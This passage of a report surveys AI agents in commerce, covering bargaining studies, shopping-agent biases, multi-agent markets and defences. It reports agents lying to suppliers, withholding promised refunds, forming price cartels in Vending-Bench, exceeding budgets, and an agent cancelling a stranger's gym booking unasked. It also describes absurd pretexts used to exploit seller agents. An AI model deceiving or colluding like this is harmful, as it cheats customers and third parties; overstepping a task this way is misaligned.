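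Agents could also fabricate evidence for honest customers. Suppose a customer whose vase broke asks an agent to get a refund, and the refund form requires a photograph. An agent focused only on completing the task might generate the photograph instead of asking the customer to take one. It would then have manipulated the refund system with fake evidence, even though the claim was true.

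## Negotiating and shopping agents that lose to the other side

A customer's agent is also a decision system when it accepts a price or picks a product without anyone checking. A seller or website can profit from its mistakes, just as customers profit from the mistakes of a company's software. The evidence comes from experiments in which agents haggle with each other and experiments in which they choose from a list of products.

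### A bargain over coffee beans

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues) describes a small market that Microsoft uses to study a single bargain. It is a simplified version of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4, while the buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. They have five turns to make offers, accept or walk away.

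Any price between $4 and $8 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the price determines how they share the gain of $4 per bean. At $6, the buyer can afford five beans, and each side gains $10. At $5, the buyer can afford six and gains $18, while the seller gains $6. At $3, the buyer buys all ten and gains $50, while the seller loses $10.

Suppose the two agents start at different prices and move towards each other by a fixed amount each round. If the seller opens at S and concedes a per round, and the buyer opens at B and concedes b per round, they meet at B + (S − B) × b/(a + b). The table assumes that the buyer opens at $2 and concedes $1 per round:

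| Seller's conduct | Final price | Seller's gain per bean |
|---|---|---|
| Opens at $10, concedes $1 per round | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| Opens at $7, concedes $1 per round | $4.50 | $0.50 |
| Opens at $10, concedes $2 per round | $4.67 | $0.67 |
| Opens at $7, concedes $2 per round | $3.67 | −$0.33 |

A seller that opens poorly or concedes too hastily loses most of its gain. One that does both sells at a loss, unless it has a firm rule against going below $4.

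Language models are prone to both mistakes. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model negotiate the price of a car and nine other terms, such as the warranty and the delivery date. The final price depended strongly on the first price either side proposed, and only weakly on how much each side cared about price. Sellers also made concessions without getting anything in return. When the seller gave way on the car's model or interior, the average price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave way.

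Telling the seller agent what the buyer wanted didn't get it better deals. Cosentino and colleagues scored each agent's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal). When only the seller received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's gain is probably not due to chance, though the seller's loss could be. The models' written reasoning showed that they had understood the list, but they used it mainly to give the buyer what it wanted.

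*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that higher opening prices generally led to higher final prices, and that buyers paid less when they made the first offer. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people reliably settled near the midpoint of the possible range, while the small model GPT-4.1-mini tended to concede too early.

Training can correct some of this. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model by reinforcement learning. The trained model opened at an average of 36 percent of the most it was willing to pay and raised its offers more slowly. In the coffee-bean market, that would be an opening offer of about $2.89.

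Larger models without such training still do badly. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, buy a product from a seller run by Gemini 3 Flash. The seller always opened with a price above the buyer's limit. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but the buyers paid close to their limit and kept almost none of the available gain. Telling the buyer to push for the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's share of the gain by 12 percentage points but hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

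The benchmark also scored whether each agent took the steps a competent negotiator would. GPT-4.1 was careless and unsuccessful in 95 percent of the purchases. The other three bargained diligently and still got poor deals about 90 percent of the time. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, was losing to a seller running the same model with a lower reasoning setting, so the seller's advantage must have come largely from its role and opening price rather than from a better model.

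### Strategies that would not fool a person

When GPT-5 played both sides of the coffee-bean market 1,000 times without special instructions, both sides gained every time. Huang and colleagues then had a language model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from Soviet history to neural networks, into about 30,000 negotiating strategies. Many relied on absurd pretexts, such as invented treaties or technical faults that supposedly limited what the buyer could pay.

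A GPT-5 buyer used these strategies against three sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2 percent of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5 percent, and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1 percent.

Those rates could understate the danger in two ways. Like Zhang's success rates for improper requests, they are averages that may hide a few strategies that nearly always work, and a buyer can keep using those. The rates also count only sales below $4, so they exclude a strategy that lowers the price from $6 to $4.10, even though it takes nearly all of the seller's gain.

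Huang and colleagues suspect that the strategies work because safety training prepares models for tricks that fool people, and these strategies would fool almost nobody. They report that the models resisted familiar tactics such as extreme opening offers, but they give no loss rate for those tactics. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the strategies' absurdity and how much from trying so many different approaches.

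### What weaker models lose

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how much a weak agent costs its owner. They had nine models haggle over consumer products. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had one of five budgets, ranging from less than that cost to more than the list price. For the comparison of strong and weak agents, they used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong one:

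| Weak model | Payment when it sold to DeepSeek-R1 | Payment when it bought from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.1% lower | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6% lower | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.9% lower | 1.1% higher |

Weak sellers received 9.5 percent less on average than DeepSeek-R1 did when it sold to another copy of itself. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes the largest of these losses as 14 percent of profit, but the figures measure the drop in payment. If the goods cost the seller 70 percent of the normal price, receiving 14 percent less would cut its profit by almost half.

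Weak buyers seem to lose much less, partly because the list price limits how much they can overpay. DeepSeek-R1 got only 6.1 percent off the list price when it bought from a copy of itself, so a buyer that got no discount would pay about 6.5 percent more than DeepSeek-R1 did. GPT-3.5 got 3.0 percent off.

Some agents broke their instructions. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 percent. Among the stronger models, Qwen2.5-14B did so in 4.8 percent of cases and the other six in 0.4 to 3.0 percent. In one case, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B sold below the wholesale cost in 7.9 percent of cases overall, and in almost 18.5 percent when the buyer's budget was very low.

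Buyer agents with large budgets sometimes paid more than the list price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the agent revealed it, although it had been instructed to do so only if strictly necessary. The seller then based its price on the answer. Even agents that stayed below the list price bargained less when they had more to spend, and the average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points between budgets. Other buyers haggled too long, continuing after the seller had named its lowest price until they ran out of rounds.

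Several of these models were already old in 2025. Newer ones break fewer explicit limits, but getting a good price has proved harder. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), GPT-5.1 made a sale in 68 percent of negotiations but scored only 0.181 on the study's measure of how much surplus the seller kept. *TERMS Bench*, a test of 13 agents, likewise found that the leading models reached almost every possible deal but differed widely in how much they gained.

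### Whether the weaker side notices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest test so far to an ordinary second-hand market. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on the workplace messaging service Slack without asking their owners for approval.

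The same market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, so nobody lost real money because of Haiku. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, or about 13 and 12 percent of the $20.05 average price. In the most striking example, the same buyer and seller agreed on $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. Participants also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. The price estimates could overstate Opus's bargaining ability if Opus was also better at finding keen buyers.

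Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance.

This evidence is only suggestive. With 28 people, the test would probably not detect a moderate preference for Opus. If the fairness scale ran from buyer to seller, Haiku's bad purchases and bad sales could also have cancelled out in the average. But the result is plausible, because someone who gets $38 for a broken bike can't know that another agent would have got $65, and may be pleased to be rid of it.

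Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices or its chance of selling. In contrast, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which covers 9,840 simulated supply-chain negotiations between nine models, found that the level of patience in the operator's instructions accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in who gained. Patience may matter more than tone because an agent that can wait has an advantage over one that is trying to finish. The best setting also depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so an operator could easily choose the wrong one.

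### Position, labels and wording

A shopping agent can lose money without haggling if it picks the wrong product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products' positions, added labels, and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because they made these changes at random, they could measure how much each one affected the agent's choice.

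Position mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the third and fourth. All three preferred the top row. The next table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
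|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

These figures come from a standard model of choice in which each feature multiplies the odds of selection by a fixed factor. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label multiplies them by about 2.9, so a 10 percent chance of selection (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 24.3 percent (2.9 to 9). Under the same choice model, the label would let a seller charge 92 percent more to Claude Sonnet 4 without losing sales, 65 percent more to GPT-4.1 and 138 percent more to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

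Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Position and labels also mattered when the agents received a plain list of product data instead of a web page, so the page layout wasn't the cause.

Sellers control their product descriptions, and Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when the buying agent was Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 when it was GPT-4.1 and 4.8 when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the best one raised market share by 23.6 points.

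Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the value of single sentences more directly. They showed an agent two products with the same ratings and specifications, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller. They used 113,472 trials on seven models and put each product first equally often. The results for headphones on three of the models were:

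| Sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Recommended by experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |

A seller would therefore need to know which model it was dealing with. The percentages also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than double the price of the alternative, which reflects its low sensitivity to price more than the effect of the sentence.

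When a sentence gave GPT-4o little reason to prefer either product, it chose the one listed first about 65 percent of the time. But with price-sensitive models, being listed first offset a price increase of at most 3.2 percent, whereas Allouah and colleagues estimated that moving to the top row offset a near doubling of the price with two of their models. The difference in design may explain much of this gap, because even a small price difference stands out between two matched products, while eight different products give the agent many other ways to justify its choice.

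Agents that choose software tools have a similar weakness. The five models in *Advertising to Agents* (2026) all preferred tools with sales copy to tools with neutral descriptions. Claims they could have checked swayed them no more than empty praise did. Praise even drew some of them towards tools that couldn't do the job.

### When a platform and its sellers exploit the same bias

A marketplace decides the order of the products, and sellers write the descriptions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates what happens when the marketplace and the sellers separately learn what makes a shopping agent buy. The collusion is "tacit" because they never communicate, and "vertical" because they are at different levels of the market, unlike the competing sellers in studies of pricing algorithms.

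The simulation has one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. In each round, the platform chooses how to weight quality against sellers' payments when it ranks the products. It can also award a badge, or add a decoy that makes another product look better. Sellers choose how much to pay for prominence and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to the agent. Both sides learn by Q-learning over 20,000 rounds, and Affonso repeated the simulation 100 times.

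The shopping agent is a formula, not a language model. It scores each product as 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias, and usually picks one with a high score. First place adds 1.30 to the score and a badge adds 1.20. A tailored description also adds to it, especially near the top of the list. The buyer's surplus is the quality of the chosen product minus its price:

| Who learns | Buyer's surplus | Change |
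|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The buyer's loss is more than twice the 17.4 percent that the two effects would add up to separately, because each side's strategy makes the other's more harmful. When the platform ranks by quality, the better sellers have the top places. They also earn more per sale, so they put more effort into their descriptions, which steers the agent towards good products. Once the platform sells the top places, the seller of a poor product can buy the position where a tailored description works best. The worst product's share of sales rises from 5.5 to 18.6 percent.

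Position bias is the main cause, and it produces a loss of 29.4 percent even with the other biases switched off. The platform's policy also matters. When Affonso fixed the ranking rule and let only the sellers learn, their efforts helped buyers as long as quality had at least a third of the weight in the ranking, but did serious harm when the ranking depended on payments alone.

The size of these losses depends heavily on the agent's scoring formula. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and costs 0.49, and the worst has a quality of 0.20 and costs 0.32. Without the bias term, their scores differ by only 0.054, so the agent would choose almost at random and the buyer's surplus would be about 0.14. In this model, a buyer is therefore better off with a biased agent that both sides exploit than with an unbiased one. The honest market does well largely because the agent's bias leads it to the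 products the platform puts first.

Real shopping agents seem to give product quality much more weight, since an extra tenth of a star in a product's rating raised its chance of selection from 10 percent to between 15 and 20 percent in the mock shop. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra loss from joint learning fell from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points but didn't disappear. The finding that the two strategies reinforce each other is therefore more credible than the 37.1 percent figure.

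### Exploitation or a difference in skill

Much of this evidence is consistent with agents losing to better negotiators, which is a normal part of trade. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for it and accepted $35. Opus negotiated better, and nothing in the example suggests that it used a trick.

Many of the shopping biases are also partly reasonable. An expert's recommendation is evidence of quality, so an agent that pays more for a recommended product may be right. GPT-4o put almost no value on audio experts' recommendation of a coffee machine, which suggests that it took the content into account. Buecheler and colleagues therefore say that their measure doesn't prove irrationality. Allouah and colleagues note that people also favour products at the top of a page and trust a platform's endorsements.

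The argument for calling this exploitation begins with choices that no preference or information could justify. When positions are assigned at random, a product's position gives an agent no reason to choose it. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, yet GPT-4o would pay 22 percent more for a product described the first way. A buyer's agent that pays more than the list price has clearly made a mistake. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers behind *The Automated but Risky Game*, told Stanford HAI that "stronger agents can exploit weaker ones".

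*When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that a model's developer was a more reliable predictor of who would gain than the model's capability ranking. A weakness is also more valuable to a seller when many shoppers use the same agent, because the seller can use one method on all of them. The same is true of insurers that all use the same system.

Both answers can be true of the same sale, since one side's lack of skill creates the error that the other side profits from. The price gap between Opus and Haiku seems to come mostly from a difference in skill. The absurd pretexts in the coffee-bean market are clearly exploitation, and the false ones are also deception. Position bias is in between. A seller may benefit from being listed near the top without having done anything to get there, while a platform that sells those places profits from the bias whether or not it knows about it.

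Someone using Haiku could avoid much of the loss by paying for Opus, but upgrading helps less against position bias. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top.

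## Markets made up of many AI agents

An agent that profits from weaker agents may lose its advantage once everyone has a similar agent. In a market with many agents, each one can exploit the others, see what happens and try again. The outcome depends on whether agents start to exploit each other without being told to, and on how the rest of the market reacts.

### Sellers with a reputation to lose

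Online marketplaces rely on ratings to keep sellers honest, because bad reviews should reduce a cheating seller's later sales. But bad reviews are a weak deterrent if the seller is about to leave or can start again under a new name. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would exploit these weaknesses.

Their simulated marketplace had ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers ran it five times for ten rounds each. Sellers chose whether to make good or poor products and what to claim about them, the platform fixed the prices, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying:

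| Product | Cost to make | Price | Value to buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, sold as good | $4 | $8 | $12 | $4 | $4 |
| Poor, sold as poor | $2 | $3 | $4 | $1 | $1 |
| Poor, sold as good | $2 | $8 | $4 | $6 | −$4 |

In every round, the researchers also asked each seller five questions about its plans, each with one exploitative answer and one cautious answer. When asked to imagine that the current round was the last, sellers chose the exploitative answer every time. They chose it 63.4 percent of the time when asked about returning under a new identity to erase bad reviews, 43.4 percent for selling poor products at the start, before buyers knew anything about them, 23.2 percent for cutting prices to build a reputation quickly, and 16.2 percent for cheating during the delay before reviews appeared.

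These answers show what sellers said they would do in a hypothetical case, which isn't the same as committing fraud. The question about a new identity described every seller as having many bad reviews because of its own past fraud, whether or not that was true. Nobody told the sellers to cheat, but they didn't have to discover the opportunity themselves. Their standing instructions were to maximise profit, and listed the profit from selling a poor product as a good one.

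The sellers' behaviour was less extreme than their answers. If all ten had switched to poor products in the final round, no good products would have been on sale, but the average number of good ones was at least 13 in every round. Sellers took a new identity about 10.6 times per run, or roughly once each. The study reports that 26 percent of the units listed in this market and 13 percent of the units sold were mislabelled. These rates should match because every listed unit sold, so they may come from different sets of runs.

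Sellers had a strong incentive to cheat, because the buyers had plenty of money and bought everything, so a bad review cost a seller nothing. A seller that spent its whole budget on mislabelled products would have earned $54 per round, compared with $16 from honestly selling good ones. The average seller earned only about $12, so GPT-4o does not seem to have been a ruthless seller or a very competent one. Human sellers also cheat more when they are about to leave. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44 percent before sellers left the site.

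The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a stake, which was $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and a seller caught lying lost the stake, turning the $6 profit from cheating into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, cheating earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly once p exceeds a quarter.

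Mislabelled sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and buyers' total gain almost doubled. Sellers earned the full $6 on each of the remaining 14 mislabelled sales, so none of them lost a stake. They had probably not offered a stake, which suggests buyers should have been warier of claims made without one.

Stakes were a less reliable remedy when the researchers let sellers exchange messages and posted news of a price war. Sellers mislabelled 8.0 sales per run with stakes and 9.8 with ratings alone. When the news was of higher platform fees or urgent debts, stakes reduced mislabelling to almost nothing. But mislabelling with ratings alone was far below 45.8 in all three tests, so the messages may have changed the sellers' behaviour more than the stakes did.

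### Competing vending machines

Models have more freedom in Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs. According to TechFeed, each model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending-machine business. It finds suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

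In a February 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated customers, suppliers and rivals. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how it promised a customer a refund and then did not pay it. Claude World reports that the model later listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies, and that it got a 40 percent discount from a supplier by falsely claiming that it bought from no one else.

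Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals, which were also AI models, into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied it months later. When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22 to 75 percent. That sale was hard bargaining rather than deception, since GPT-5.2 could have refused.

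Newer models have not become steadily more honest. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and dropped the other tactics. A month later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8.

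TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes and refunded customers just $8.54 over six runs. The model joined price-fixing schemes and then broke 11 truces with its rivals, while OpenAI's model broke two and Moonshot AI's Kimi broke one. When one model breaks such a deal, a rival that keeps its price high loses sales to it. But customers may benefit, because the deal was keeping prices up.

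Agents that cheated did not reliably win. In the July 2026 contest, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer with a faulty item and earned more than Claude Opus 4.7, which refunded none.

The agents also had an unusually strong motive. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's tests, quotes a threat in one Arena test's instructions to shut down all but the most profitable agents. Opus 4.8 reasoned that price coordination was "allowed in this sim", so it knew no real customer would pay more. In Anthropic's live shops, by contrast, Claude's main fault was giving too much away. Vending-Bench shows that models can think of these tactics themselves when only profit counts, but it can't show how often they would use them in a real business.

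### The cancelled gym booking

An AI agent jumped a gym's queue in Australia without being instructed to beat anyone. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that a man named Andrew used the open-source agent OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book classes. The agent found that it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed.

Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had cancelled the first person's place as a test, which had moved Andrew up to third. The gym's software checked whether users were allowed to make a booking or join a list, but it let anyone cancel anyone else's place. Andrew told the agent to put the other person back on the list, but it couldn't.

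Accounts differ on whether the agent acted before Andrew's request. The Next Web, which relies on reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that the cancellation came before the request, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that it came after. A security researcher quoted by The Next Web blames Andrew, because the gym offered no legitimate way to move up the list. But in neither account did Andrew ask the agent to remove anybody. The Australian government's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) links the case to "specification gaming", in which an agent technically achieves its goal in a way the user did not intend.

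The security expert Schneier (2026) writes in *AI Genie in the Wild* that he had been using examples like this as hypotheticals in talks. The case is good evidence that an ordinary errand can lead an agent to harm a third party.

Such a trick is much less useful when everyone can use it. If every member had an agent like Andrew's, each could remove the people ahead of them from the list, and a place on it would mean little. Andrew had his agent report the flaw to the software company. A fix would also protect his own place from any other agent that found the flaw.

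### Bubbles in a market of forecasters

Agents can also profit from each other's predictable behaviour without breaking any rules, and in doing so they can move a whole market. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 experiment on price bubbles, with language models in place of people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period, and the interest rate is 5 percent, so its fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. But its price depends on what the agents expect the next price to be:

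price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If all six agents forecast the fundamental value of 60, the price is 60, but if all six forecast 200, the price is about 193, so a shared forecast of a high price largely produces that price. Agents earn up to 1,300 per period for an accurate forecast and nothing if they are off by more than 7. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods.

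When all six agents used the same model, the results for most models hardly varied between runs. The price stayed at or very close to 60 with Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Four other models, including o3 and Qwen3-14B, formed a bubble in every run. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment also formed one.

The researchers then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six formed bubbles when they traded among copies of themselves, but the mixed market had a bubble in about half of the runs, sometimes after 25 calm periods. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini did not hold the price at 60, because they changed their forecasts when it moved away. Changing the forecast was sensible for each of them, since an agent that keeps forecasting 60 earns nothing when the price is 200.

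To see how strong models adapt, Saxena and colleagues placed one of them among five copies of Qwen3-14B:

| Sixth agent | Its earnings per period | Average earnings of the Qwen agents | Periods for the bubble to reach its peak | Periods for the price to halve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini's explanations show that it worked out how the other agents were forecasting and then predicted their forecasts. GPT-5 Mini gave up its belief in the fundamental value more gradually and earned less than the simpler models around it. When a sixth Qwen agent took the place of either model, bubbles took 6.6 periods to peak and 8.6 to halve. Compared with this baseline, bubbles were sharper with Gemini and gentler with GPT-5 Mini.

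Saxena and colleagues describe Gemini as exploiting the Qwen agents, which is true only in a loose sense, because the experiment paid each agent for its own accuracy and Gemini did not take its earnings from the others. The Qwen agents earned only slightly less with Gemini in the market than with GPT-5 Mini. In a real market, better forecasts would let Gemini profit at the other agents' expense by trading with them.

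Gemini also had an advantage in knowledge, because it recognised the 2008 experiment and sometimes used the price formula, which the instructions did not include. The researchers tested only one mixture in which the outcome varied between runs, since the markets with five Qwen agents always produced bubbles.

### A gain from an agent that nobody uses

Whoever sets a market's rules may also react predictably. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes how a player can profit from this by making a new AI agent available.

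In one example, Alice and Bob have to divide a sum of money, and each chooses a language model to bargain for them. A regulator sets the rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages and whether there is a deadline. The regulator wants the fairest result, meaning the smallest gap between what Alice and Bob receive.

1. Four models are available. For each set of rules, the regulator works out which models the players will choose, assuming that neither can do better by switching alone. It picks the rules called Market 4, which give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, for a fairness score of 1.00.
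2. Alice releases a fifth model, which Bob can use too.
3. If the rules stayed the same, Alice would use the new model, and fairness would fall to 0.976.
4. The regulator therefore switches to Market 8, where the fairness score is 0.990.
5. Under the new rules, neither player wants to use the fifth model. Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46.

Alice gains 0.03 and Bob loses 0.04 because of a model that neither of them uses. The regulator made the best choice available at each step, but Alice could foresee its reaction. A buyer exploits a shop's pricing software in a similar way by posting a low price of its own to lower the shop's price.

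Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 cases in which a new model became available, using records of 13 models in bargaining, trading and persuasion games. In about a third of the cases where one player gained and the other lost, neither player used the new model. This figure measures only how often the opportunity to gain this way arises, because the researchers added the models themselves and no player planned a release.

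The example also works only if the regulator can predict the result under every set of rules and change the rules at will. Few public regulators can do that, but an online marketplace that constantly tests and adjusts its own rules comes closer. Refusing to change the rules is also risky, since it left the regulator worse off by its own measure in roughly 40 percent of cases.

### Arguments about an economy of agents

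The main argument for an economy of agents is that it would lower transaction costs, as Shahidi and colleagues expect. The reputation market suggests that low transaction costs aren't enough. Buyers and sellers together gained about $2,010 per run with ratings alone and $3,111 when sellers could stake money on their claims. Trading was equally easy in both markets, so more than a third of the possible gain depended on whether the rules discouraged cheating.

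Easy communication also makes collusion easier. The models in Vending-Bench could fix prices by sending a few emails, and customers paid more as a result. If an agent can easily collect quotes from twenty sellers, the sellers' agents can just as easily contact each other, although Opus 5's broken truces suggest that their agreements may not last.

Critics worry that people with better agents will take most of the gains. The price gap between Claude Opus and Claude Haiku in Anthropic's staff market supports this, and so does Gemini's lead over the Qwen agents. But GPT-5 Mini earned less than Qwen3-14B despite being a stronger model, so an agent's general ability doesn't determine its profit. The Poisoned Apple result adds a different inequality, so far found only in theory and simulation, between companies that can release new agents and everyone else, who can only choose from those available.

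Another worry is that agents reacting to one another will make markets unstable, as when two sellers' pricing rules drove the price of a biology book above $23 million. *Machine Spirits* is the most direct evidence that language models can also destabilize markets this way. Mixing different models was not the only cause of instability, because six identical Qwen agents formed bubbles every time. The mixture did not protect the market either, although variety can protect insurers from a shared flaw. A regulator that tested each of the six models separately would have found no bubbles with four of them, and could not have predicted what the mixture would do in any particular run.

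Real markets have some protection against mispricing that the experiment lacked. In the experiment, each agent's forecast had the same weight, so an agent that was sure the price was too high could not put more money behind its view. A large trader in a real market could, although arbitrage has only partly corrected prices on prediction markets.

The agents stood to earn more in a calmer market. Among the Qwen agents, Gemini 3 Flash earned 535.5 per period, more than any of them. In a market of its own copies, where every forecast was exactly 60, each copy earned the maximum of 1,300.

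## Making automated decisions harder to exploit

A firm can change how its own system answers, prices, learns and pays out, even though it can't choose which agents its customers use. A few of these changes cap how much any agent could gain, however capable it is. Most only make profitable inconsistencies rarer or harder to reach, and nearly all of them leave honest customers worse off in some way.

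### Correcting and averaging forecasts

The most direct repair is to move a system's probabilities to the nearest coherent set before it quotes them. The stock forecasts of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 would become 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which leaves no Dutch book. To make this correction, the firm needs all the related answers at once, but customers usually ask one question per session. The firm could have the model answer all the related questions in advance, correct the answers and give every customer quotes from the stored list. That is practical for an insurer with a fixed set of products, but not for a chatbot that takes any question.

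Correcting a model's answers so that they agree does not necessarily make them more accurate. Dragonevskiy tested this kind of correction on a small model's answers to 206 pairs of related claims. Accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 percent on pairs consisting of a claim and its negation. It fell from 50.0 to 46.8 percent on pairs that worded one claim in two ways, because the model was guessing and forcing its answers to agree moved its estimates further from the truth.

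A firm can also ask its model the same question several times and average the answers. Andrews and Sarkar did this with up to five answers per question. Averaging can't increase an exploiter's guaranteed profit, but it reduced that profit only modestly. Averaging removes random variation, but GPT-OSS-120B's answers seldom varied between passes, and most of its contradictions were not random.

The firm could tackle another fault by averaging quotes over different wordings. The imitator trained on two authors gives a quote of 0.60 for a claim written in formal style and 0.40 for the same claim in informal style. If the firm asked every question in both styles and averaged the results, everyone would get 0.50. Each quote would then take two calls to the model, and the firm would have to guess which features of the wording matter.

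For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent is a majority vote. If a system approves a certain refund request 30 percent of the time, a majority vote of five independent runs approves it about 16 percent of the time. If the system approves it half the time, so does the vote. Voting therefore helps least with the close calls that a persistent agent looks for.

### Training against a simulated trader

Dragonevskiy also tried to remove the contradictions from the model itself. During training, the model gives probabilities for claims with a known logical relation, such as a claim and its negation. A simulated trader places the bets that guarantee it the largest profit at those probabilities, and training adjusts the model to reduce that profit.

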